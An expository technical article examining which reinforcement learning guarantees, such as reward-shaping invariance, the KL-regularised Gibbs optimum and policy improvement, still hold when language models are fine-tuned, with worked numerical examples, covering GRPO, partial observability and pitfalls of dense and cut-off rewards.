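# Which reinforcement learning guarantees still hold when language models are fine-tuned

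## What do the theorems promise, and what changes when the policy is a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers worked out much of the theory on problems small enough to write out in full, such as a maze or a simple board game. Since 2019 they have also applied it to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and it is now a standard stage in training them. Developers use it to make a model's answers more helpful and less harmful, and to improve its mathematics and code. Confidence that these methods do what their designers intend is based partly on theorems from the older setting. Some of those theorems apply to language models unchanged, but others require conditions that no language model meets.

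### States, actions, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation in which the program has to choose, here the room's temperature. The *action* is what it chooses, here whether the heater is on or off. The room then warms or cools, which produces a new state, and the program receives a *reward* of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and in general it assigns a probability to every action in every state. This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

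The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that with γ = 0.9 the rewards 0, 1, 1 give a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The *value function* of a policy π is the expected return from each state when the program follows π from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

A companion function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return when the program takes action a in state s and then follows π. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Every finite discounted problem has at least one optimal policy (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

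A problem is *tabular* when the policy or value function has a separate, freely adjustable entry for every state and action. A thermostat that reads whole degrees from 50 to 90 has 41 states and two actions, so 82 numbers describe any Q function completely. The learner can correct one without changing the other 81. Many proofs rely on this independence because they add up the gains from improving the policy in one state at a time.

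### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the usual formulation, set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes with the last token. This is the *token MDP*. Many methods instead treat the whole response as one action, chosen given the prompt, which is the *contextual bandit view*. In both cases the policy is the language model.

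Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. Developers then collect preference data, which consists of many thousands of comparisons between answers. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The second answer was recorded as preferred.

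The next step is to fit a *reward model*, typically a copy of a language model that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. The fit assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

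In the last step, the language model generates responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later systems followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this stage. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained only to maximize the score will end up exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

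The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute the divergence of a policy from the reference, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each response, and average these logarithms using the policy's own probabilities. Suppose that only two responses exist and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of

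0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of zero, one that always picks the same response has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that uses a response to which the reference gives zero probability has an infinite divergence. Training maximises the *KL-regularised objective*, which is expected reward minus β times the divergence. If the first response earns 1, the second earns 0 and β is 0.5, then the reference scores 0.5, a policy that always picks the first response scores about 0.65, and one that picks it with probability 0.9 scores about 0.72. The best policy here usually picks the first response but sometimes picks the second.

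When a program can check the answers to a task, training does not require a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is typically 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise. The research institute Ai2 used RLVR on about 10,000 prompts as the final training stage for Tülu 3, an openly documented model. The company DeepSeek made RLVR the centre of training for its reasoning model R1.

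### The theorems

Six results do most of the theoretical work.

- Shaping invariance: for any function Φ of states, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved.
- Bradley-Terry identifiability: if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every response, up to one unknown constant per prompt.
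- The Gibbs optimum: among all possible policies, the maximiser of the KL-regularised objective is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.
- The DPO equivalence: direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to preference pairs with no separate reward model, has the same optimum as RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model.
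- Policy improvement: a new policy that favours the actions with above-average value under the old policy, and stays close enough to the old policy, earns at least as high a return.
- Sample complexity: in a tabular problem with S states and A actions, a number of samples of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithmic factors, is enough to find a policy within ε of the best, and in the worst case no algorithm manages with fewer.

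### The change of scale

A modern vocabulary holds around 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, so a single prompt has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. A tabular policy would need about that many entries for that one prompt, while a very large language model has perhaps 10¹² parameters for all prompts. Episodes are also long. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) puts a multi-turn conversation at 10,000 actions or more, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

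Learning cannot consist of filling in a table of all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A training run that sampled a billion responses to one prompt would have tried one in 10⁴⁹⁹¹ of them, and a sample-complexity bound proportional to the size of the table would require more data than anyone could ever collect. Learning may still succeed, because almost all of those sequences are gibberish and a pretrained model already gives them almost no probability.

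Function approximation is the first problem for the theorems. A neural network represents its policy with shared parameters, so raising the probability of one response to one prompt also changes the probabilities of other responses to other prompts. This sharing lets training on some prompts help with the rest, but it removes the independence that tabular proofs depend on. It also means that the network cannot represent most conceivable policies. A theorem about the best of all policies then needs a further assumption, that the best policy is *realisable*, meaning that some setting of the parameters produces it. The essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* treats this assumption as fairly reasonable for very large networks, at least approximately. It objects to a stronger assumption that many proofs add, "completeness", which roughly means that whenever the algorithm updates a function in the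 class the network can represent, the result must also be in that class. Enlarging a class of value functions can destroy completeness, whereas practitioners expect a bigger network to help. The essay concludes that "RL theory is at odds with RL practice".

Finite samples cause a different problem, because many classical results assume exact expectations or let the learner try every action as often as it likes. In a small experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but the researchers tested the effect of starting probability directly by training models further before reinforcement learning began. Models trained to produce the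 quotation learned quickly, while models trained to suppress it did not learn at all, because they never produced the response that would have earned a reward. With a denser reward that gave partial credit for coming close, models could learn behaviour that had been almost absent at the start, so the obstacle was too little information in the reward rather than a fixed limit on what the model could represent. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any post-training algorithm may in the worst case need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

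The structure of token states also affects how the theorems apply. A token MDP is unusual because every action leads to one known next state and the text only grows. This makes some classical assumptions trivially true and some classical tools of little use.

### Guarantees about the objective, the optimum and the algorithm

How well a theorem carries over to language models depends mostly on what it guarantees. Some guarantees are about the *objective* and describe how it ranks policies. Others are about the *optimum*, the policy ranked highest. The rest are about the *algorithm* that searches for that policy: whether each step helps, whether the steps converge, and how much data they take.

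Shaping invariance is a guarantee about the objective. It applies to all policies, though it is usually stated only for optimal ones. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) points out that shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(state) under any policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) likewise describes the shaped problem as preserving the ordering of policies. Bradley-Terry identifiability also concerns the objective, specifically how much of it the data can reveal. The constant that stays unknown for each prompt does not affect the ranking. The Gibbs formula and the DPO equivalence describe an optimum, while policy improvement and the tabular sample bound are about algorithms.

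Suppose a policy answers "yes" or "no" to two equally common prompts, and its only parameter is p, the probability of "yes" on both. On prompt A, "yes" earns 1 and "no" earns 0. On prompt B, "yes" earns 0 and "no" earns 0.6. A tabular policy could answer "yes" to A and "no" to B, for an average reward of 0.8. The one-parameter policy earns 0.3 + 0.2p on average, which reaches at most 0.5, at p = 1. The description of the optimum is still correct, but no value of p produces that policy. An algorithm that improves one prompt at a time does worse, because every step that helps on A hurts on B. Adding 5 to both rewards on prompt B raises every policy's average reward by exactly 2.5, so it doesn't change how any two values of p compare.

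A ranking guarantee of this sort carries over because it holds for every policy, including those a neural network can represent. This needs no realisability assumption and no samples. A statement about the best of all policies carries over to a smaller set only if that set contains the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the Gibbs formula as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective, not as a way to compute anything by listing responses.

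A theorem about an optimum sometimes comes with a result that covers other policies too. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states such a result for the KL-regularised objective: any policy with a finite divergence from the reference falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. In the earlier example with two responses, where β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy picks the better one with probability 0.88. The policy that always picks it has a divergence of 0.127 from the Gibbs policy, so it falls short by 0.063. The identity does not require a tabular policy, so it ranks all the policies that a network can represent, even when the Gibbs policy is not among them.

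Guarantees about algorithms are the easiest to lose, because they depend on the update rule, the step size and the sampling as well as on the policy class. Policy iteration, the standard tabular example, computes Q for the current policy, switches every state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats. Chi and colleagues give the classical result that each round multiplies the bound on the error by γ, so with γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce it to about half a percent of its initial size. No one can run this procedure on a table with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. Newer theory is aimed at the training that developers actually do. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, a sharp threshold in step size separates convergence from divergence, and that the effective learning rate has to shrink as responses get longer. This is useful guidance, but a developer can lose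 the guarantee by changing one setting.

Even a ranking guarantee does not determine which policy training will find, since two objectives with identical rankings can be very different to learn from. It also covers only the objective in the theorem, which may not be the one that the training code optimises. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, adds a potential difference as a reward term and cites shaping invariance to justify it. The method applies that term to whole responses and rescales it within groups of them, as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does, so the conditions of the theorem no longer hold exactly. *TACO* therefore calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

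## Are token states Markov, and what follows from it?

A state is *Markov* if it meets the condition that defines an MDP, so that the earlier history adds nothing to it:

P(next state, reward | state, action) = P(next state, reward | state, action, all earlier states and actions)

Most tabular theorems need the Markov property because they assign a single value V(s) to each state. If the expected return from a state depends on how it was reached, no single value exists.

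The latest token alone is not a Markov state. Suppose a grader is looking for the answer 12, and two responses end with "the answer is 12" and "the answer is not 12". In both, the last token is the same and the next action is to stop, but the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes the whole contents of the context window as the state.

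A state consisting of the prompt and all tokens so far is Markov by construction, because it already contains the full history. The same is true of any process whose state is a complete record of its past, so the property is not specific to language. It also holds whichever neural network is used as the policy, because the Markov property concerns the environment.

### A tree of prefixes

Every prefix has exactly one predecessor, which is the same text without its last token. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished responses at the leaves. Each action makes the text longer, so no state occurs twice within a response.

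In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so what the program learns about that square on one route helps on all the others. The prefixes "2 + 2 is" and "two plus two is" never lead to the same state. A tabular method would have to learn the value of each separately, and only a neural network's shared parameters allow learning about one to affect the other.

Long prefixes hardly ever recur across responses. If each token of a 200-token prefix has probability 0.8, the whole prefix has probability 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A billion new responses to the same prompt would almost certainly not reproduce it.

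After each action, Q-learning, a standard tabular method, moves the entry Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward plus the highest Q in the next state. The classical proof that these entries converge to the right values requires the program to try every action in every state infinitely often. A language model gives every token some positive probability, so an endless run that kept returning to every prompt would meet this condition. In any run that could finish, almost every entry would never be updated, so the theorem remains true but gives no information about real training.

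### The value of a prefix

The tree also has advantages. A trainer knows in advance that choosing a token appends it to the text, whereas a robot has to learn what its actions do. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) calls this the essential observation about RLHF. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that all the randomness comes from the policy. A trainer can also return the model to any prefix and sample new continuations from there.

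Known, deterministic transitions give the KL-regularised objective an unusually simple value function. Let R be the reward of a finished response, and let V(s) be the highest value of the objective that any policy can achieve from prefix s onwards. For a finished response, V = R. At an unfinished prefix, the policy chooses a probability π(a) for each next token a, and each token leads to a single new prefix, sa. So

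V(s) = max over π of Σ π(a) [V(sa) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))].

Now define Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(V(sa)/β), and let π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(V(sa)/β)/Z, which is the Gibbs policy for a single token. Substituting π\* shows that the sum being maximised equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when π = π\*, so the maximum is β log Z. Therefore

exp(V(s)/β) = Σ π_ref(a) exp(V(sa)/β).

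In words, the exponentiated value of a prefix is the average of the exponentiated values one token later, weighted by the reference policy. Each of those is an average over the token after that, and so on to the end of the response. These nested averages combine into one average over complete continuations:

**V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s]**

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves this formula for every prefix when transitions are deterministic. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula's exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

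In one example, each response has two tokens, each either x or y. The reference policy gives x and y a probability of 0.5 each at every step, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward R | exp(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 |
| xy | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| yx | 0.25 | 0.6 | 3.32 |
| yy | 0.25 | 0.6 | 3.32 |

After x, the average of the last column is 4.19, so V(x) = 0.5 × ln 4.19 ≈ 0.72. After y, V(y) = 0.6. At the prompt, the average over all four responses is 3.76, so the value is about 0.66. The optimal policy chooses x first with probability 0.5 × 4.19/3.76 ≈ 0.56, and then x again with probability 0.88.

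The reference policy's average reward is 0.5 after x and 0.6 after y. The regularised value still ranks x higher, because a better policy can produce xx more often. V approaches the reference policy's average reward as β grows, and the highest reward reachable from the prefix as β shrinks to zero.

The formula needs only samples from the reference policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the formula to estimate a prompt's value from several sampled responses, and gives conditions that limit the estimation error. A small β can make the estimate very poor. If β = 0.05 and one continuation in a million earns 1 while the others earn 0, the true value is about 0.31, because exp(1/β) is about 485 million. A sample of 1,000 continuations would almost always contain no success and give an estimate of 0.

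With exact values for all prefixes, it would be easy to generate text from the optimal policy by multiplying each next-token probability by exp(V(sa)/β), rescaling and sampling. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out that computing these values is typically intractable, and that small errors in learned values build up over a response. In one of their examples, a correct sampler chooses tokens a and b half the time each, but the learned value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever a prefix ends in a. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the sampler writes about 524 a's on average instead of 500, a large shift given that the correct standard deviation is about 16. To limit such errors, their algorithm sometimes deletes tokens and tries again. They prove that, for a broad class of value errors, its accuracy does not degrade as responses get longer.

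### Does the problem collapse into a bandit?

The token MDP and the contextual bandit view assign the same expected reward to every policy. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and its KL penalty is the sum of its token penalties. The bandit depends only on the total reward of a response, so dividing that total differently among the tokens does not change the bandit. *ArCHer* (2024) establishes a similar equivalence for conversations, where an action can be a whole message or a single token. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the bandit view is appealing mainly because the learner has no unknown dynamics to explore.

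*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a contextual bandit as a problem in which the action has no effect on the next state. Each token affects the next prefix, so fine-tuning a language model is a contextual bandit problem only when the whole response counts as one action.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the usual formulation reduces to a contextual bandit and that GRPO then becomes a form of supervised training. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the resulting weight. When rewards are 0 and 1, correct responses to a prompt share one positive weight and incorrect responses share one negative weight, so the update raises the probability of the correct responses and lowers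 that of the incorrect ones. The paper calls this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, a cycle in which the model generates answers, a checker sorts them, and the model trains on them.

The methods were compared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The scores are percentages of test problems solved.

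| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO without KL term | Filtered, correct only | Filtered, correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, filtered training on both correct and incorrect responses also came close to GRPO with larger models, scoring 83.7 against 82.4 with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.5 against 92.1 with Qwen3-8B. But GSM8K is a poor test of the equivalence, because the 1.5B model scored 76.0 on it after training only to make incorrect responses less likely. The same procedure scored zero on Countdown, where GRPO also beat filtered training by 5.5 points with the 1.5B model. The standard error of such a difference is about 2 points for a test of about 1,000 problems,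 so the choice of test problems probably does not explain the gap.

The derivation depends on three simplifications, which matter to different degrees.

- **No KL term.** Filtered training has no such penalty, so the algebra needs β = 0. In the experiments, removing the penalty changed GRPO's score by between 0.6 and 4.7 points. The original β was only 0.001, so these runs say little about training with a strong penalty.
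- **No clipping.** GRPO uses the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model generated it, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a set range. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the simplification is exact. Later updates on the same batch can reach the limits. The experiments did not test this simplification, because the filtered method kept both the ratios and the clipping.
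- **Binary rewards.** Graded rewards would give each response its own weight, so the method would be weighted training rather than filtering. Even with binary rewards the weights differ. If one response in five is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 2 and each incorrect one −0.5, so the two sides balance. The filtered method always used 0.5 for both, which gave the four incorrect responses four times the total weight of the correct one. This may have contributed to the gap on Countdown, although the 0.5B model shows no such gap.

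The reduction to supervised learning doesn't really depend on token states. Policy-gradient methods in any environment raise or lower the log-probability of sampled actions according to a weight. A robot trained with one weight per episode would also be doing a kind of supervised learning on its own behaviour. For both the robot and the language model, the data change as the policy changes, unlike in ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

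GRPO does not use the structure of the tree. In the two-token example, the value rises from 0.66 to 0.72 with the first x and then to 1 with the second, so the second token contributed much more, but GRPO gives both the same credit. This need not push the policy in the wrong direction. Zhang proves, for a related token-level objective, that using the final reward in place of each token's own advantage adds noise but no bias. Separately, GRPO divides by response length, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over more tokens when the answer is long. Samineni and colleagues attribute much of the growth in response length during training to this. They criticize the current formulation, but in the conference abstract of *RL in Name Only?* they express continued confidence in reinforcement learning more broadly as a tool for post-training.

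### Tools and other people

A language model acting as an agent alternates between writing text and receiving messages from users or results from tools. These results can be random. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a command that turns off the lights 90% of the time. Randomness alone does not break the Markov property if the agent can see whether the lights are off.

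Randomness in the environment does break the closed form for V. Zhang gives a counterexample with only one possible action, followed by a fair coin toss that pays 1 or 0, so the value is 0.5. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.72, the same as for prefix x above. That was correct for x because the policy could favour the better continuation, but the policy can't influence the coin toss. The correct recursion uses the exponential average for the policy's choices and an ordinary average for random outcomes in the environment, so the two no longer combine into one formula.

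*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that β times the log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference still equals the optimal advantage of an action when tool outputs are random, but no longer recovers the reward itself. The paper also notes that agents take irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, after which a trainer cannot simply return to an earlier point and try again, as it can with plain text.

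### Where the Markov property fails

The Markov property fails when the state leaves out information that affects later outcomes. Suppose an agent reads that it must not delete a certain folder, and the software later replaces its messages with a summary that omits the warning. Another agent never received the warning but has an identical summary. Deleting the folder has different consequences in the two cases, although the state looks the same.

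The missing information may also never have been in the text. An adult and the parent of a toddler can send the same question about a painkiller dose. For a single response, this causes no difficulty in principle, because R becomes the average reward over everyone who might send that prompt. In a conversation, the model can ask who the medicine is for, which is useful only because that fact is hidden. Agents face the same problem with unread files, web pages and inboxes.

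Researchers usually describe such tasks as *partially observable* MDPs (POMDPs), in which the environment has a true state but the agent receives only observations of it. *TSR* (2026) uses this description for games, navigation and web tasks, and *AgentGym-RL* (2025) uses it for multi-turn agent tasks in general. Papers differ in what information they give the policy. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it the full history. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all tool calls and outputs, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), the model's input is only the part of the state that is visible or necessary for its decision. *Multi²* (2026) writes both the policy and its value estimates as functions of the current observation, which is sound only if that observation retains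 everything relevant from the past.

For example, a form might have two buttons, A and B, only one of which works, as decided beforehand by a coin toss. Pressing the wrong button brings back the same form, and the agent has two attempts. An agent that remembers its first attempt can always succeed by pressing A and then, if needed, B. An agent that uses only the current screen succeeds half the time if it always presses the same button, and 75% of the time if it chooses at random on each attempt, which is its best policy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, but that theorem fails here if the screen is treated as the state.

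The full transcript fixes this because it determines how likely each hidden possibility is. Those probabilities form the *belief state*, which is also sufficient. In the example, the belief that A works starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 after A fails. But even when the state contains enough information, a network may not use it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the state as all the observations so far, yet lists loops of unproductive actions as a recurring failure.

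Theorems that assign values to states require the state to be the full transcript or the belief state. These include the recursions for V and Q, the convergence of policy iteration, and improvement bounds that sum advantages over states. Results about the total reward of an episode do not require Markov states. Shaping terms cancel along any sequence of states. A gradient estimate based on the reward of complete episodes remains unbiased even when the policy sees only a summary of the transcript, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters.

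If the state is the full transcript, the states again form a tree, in which long histories almost never repeat. A belief state can merge many histories into one state, but no one can compute it exactly for a real user or website. A summary written by the model at best approximates the belief state, and the state-based theorems apply exactly only if the summary preserves the probabilities of all future observations and rewards.

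## Does reward shaping still leave the best policy unchanged?

When the only reward comes with the last token, it doesn't directly show which earlier tokens helped. Designers of reinforcement learning systems have long dealt with late rewards by adding smaller ones along the way. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can easily produce the wrong behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

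### The theorem

The shaping term of Ng, Harada and Russell, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, avoids this problem. Moving to a state with a higher Φ, or *potential*, earns a bonus. When γ = 1, moving back costs exactly as much, so riding in circles gains nothing. The theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F has this form, the shaped problem has the same optimal policies as the original one, whatever the environment and the original reward.
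- Necessity: if F does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which F makes a suboptimal policy look best.

Necessity matters to a designer who has to choose F without knowing the environment or the reward, but someone who knows them has more freedom. For example, adding a second copy of the original reward doubles every return and changes no optimal policy, although the addition usually isn't a difference of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus published a result similar to the sufficiency half in 1975, and Jenner and colleagues in 2022 weakened the 1999 necessity proof's assumption about the possible transitions.

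### Why it is true

Klassen's slides prove sufficiency from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q in each state in terms of the optimal Q in the next. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers the optimal Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this proof. Because the proof concerns the best action in each state, on its own it covers only policies that are free to take that action in every state.

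Adding up the shaping rewards of a single episode is simpler and proves more. Let a response pass through the prefixes s₀, s₁, …, s_N, where s₀ is the prompt. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the sum for episodes that end:

Σ γⁱ[γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with i running from 0 to N − 1.

With three tokens and γ = 1, the left side is (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂). Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave Φ₃ − Φ₀.

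If Φ is a fixed function and equals zero at every ending, shaping therefore lowers the return of every response by Φ(prompt). The expected return J of a policy π becomes

J_Φ(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(prompt)].

The prompts do not depend on the policy, so the last term is the same for all policies. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) states the theorem in this form for language model agents.

This version therefore covers any restricted set of policies, such as those a network can represent. It also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty does not depend on the reward, so shaping shifts the regularised objective by the same constant. In the Gibbs policy, the shift multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by exp(−Φ(prompt)/β), and rescaling the weights to sum to one cancels this factor.

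Shaping affects training when each token gets its own weight, based on the reward collected from that point on, but not when the trainer gives each response one total and compares it with the totals for other responses to the same prompt. With γ = 1, shaping changes a token's weight from R to R − Φ(s). If Φ(s) = 0.9 after a promising start, the next token gets a weight of 0.1 when the ending is correct (R = 1) and −0.9 when it is wrong (R = 0). Because Φ(s) depends only on the prefix, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates less noisy. *Reward Shaping* makes the related point that shaping leaves the advantage of every action unchanged. Shaping would therefore not help a trainer that already had the exact advantages.

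### Dense rewards on a tree of prefixes

Developers often want to reward a model for good intermediate steps as well as for the final answer. Because the prefixes form a tree, a simple test shows whether such rewards change the objective.

Let r and r′ be two token-level rewards that give every finished response to a prompt the same total. For any prefix s, let D(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens from the prompt to s. Only one route leads from the prompt to any given prefix, so D is a function of the state. For the next token a,

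r′(s, a) − r(s, a) = D(sa) − D(s).

This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and Φ = D. The potential is zero at the prompt, where the sum is empty, and at every ending, where the totals agree. So every way of dividing a response's reward among its tokens is a form of shaping that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The two-token example from the previous section had rewards of 1 for xx, 0 for xy, and 0.6 for both yx and yy. A trainer could instead give a reward of 0.5 for a first x and 0.6 for a first y. The second token would then get 0.5 in xx, −0.5 in xy, and 0 after y, where either choice leads to the same total. Each sequence's total reward would be unchanged. The first-token rewards are the potentials of x and y, which are the reference policy's average rewards after each.

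By the same construction, any token reward on a token tree fits the theorem's formula for F, even an arbitrary one. If a response earns 0.1 each time it uses the word "therefore", let Φ be the bonus accumulated so far. Each new bonus is then a difference of potentials, as the formula requires. But the potential at the end varies from one response to another, so the bonus can change how responses rank. Only the theorem's condition on the potential at the end prevents this.

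F must give all responses to the same prompt the same total to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If F gives one response d more in total than another, the original reward could put the second response ahead by d/2 and all others far behind. Adding F would then make the first response the best.

A developer can therefore check whether a dense reward changes the objective by adding it up over each response and subtracting the outcome reward. If the difference is the same for every response to a prompt, the objective has not changed. Most process rewards, which score the steps of a solution, fail this test. If each step that a checker accepts earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a correct five-step solution scores 1.5, while a wrong one with 16 accepted steps scores 1.6. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, and that even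 a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which episodes are preferred. It therefore does not claim that its own rewards, which a language model writes, leave the best policy unchanged. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for an action such as checking or revising can change the optimal policy. They train their system, which decides when an agent should retrieve, draft, check or submit, only on the quality of the final result.

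A process reward leaves the best policy unchanged if each step earns the *change* in a score, called the potential, that returns to zero at the end. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which uses feedback from the Lean proof checker, describes an ideal version in which the potential rises along a correct proof and collapses at the first error. This potential would be an increasing function of the true value of each prefix. The paper does not assume this value is known, so it presents the construction as a "normative model" rather than a source of guarantees. Lacking the true value would not by itself break invariance, because the theorem allows any potential, however inaccurate. A poor potential would make the step rewards less informative and might increase the number of samples needed, but the step rewards would still cancel.

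### Endings and cut-off answers

If a problem never ends and γ is below 1, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. With γ at 0.99, it falls to about 0.004% of Φ(s_N) after 1,000 tokens. But a language model's responses end, and γ is usually set to 1 in training, so the term stays equal to Φ(s_N).

Grześ illustrates the danger with a choice between two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Grześ had previously suggested setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero, but explains in the 2017 paper that this doesn't work because the total then depends on the potential one step before the end, which can vary just as much. The potential itself has to be zero wherever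 an episode stops.

A response also stops when it reaches the length limit set for training. Code that sets Φ to zero only when the model ends its answer will miss these responses. For example, the prompt might have a potential of 0.3, and a promising answer might keep a potential of 0.9 when the limit cuts it off.

| Answer | Original reward | Potential at the ending | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|
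| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |
| Cut off | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

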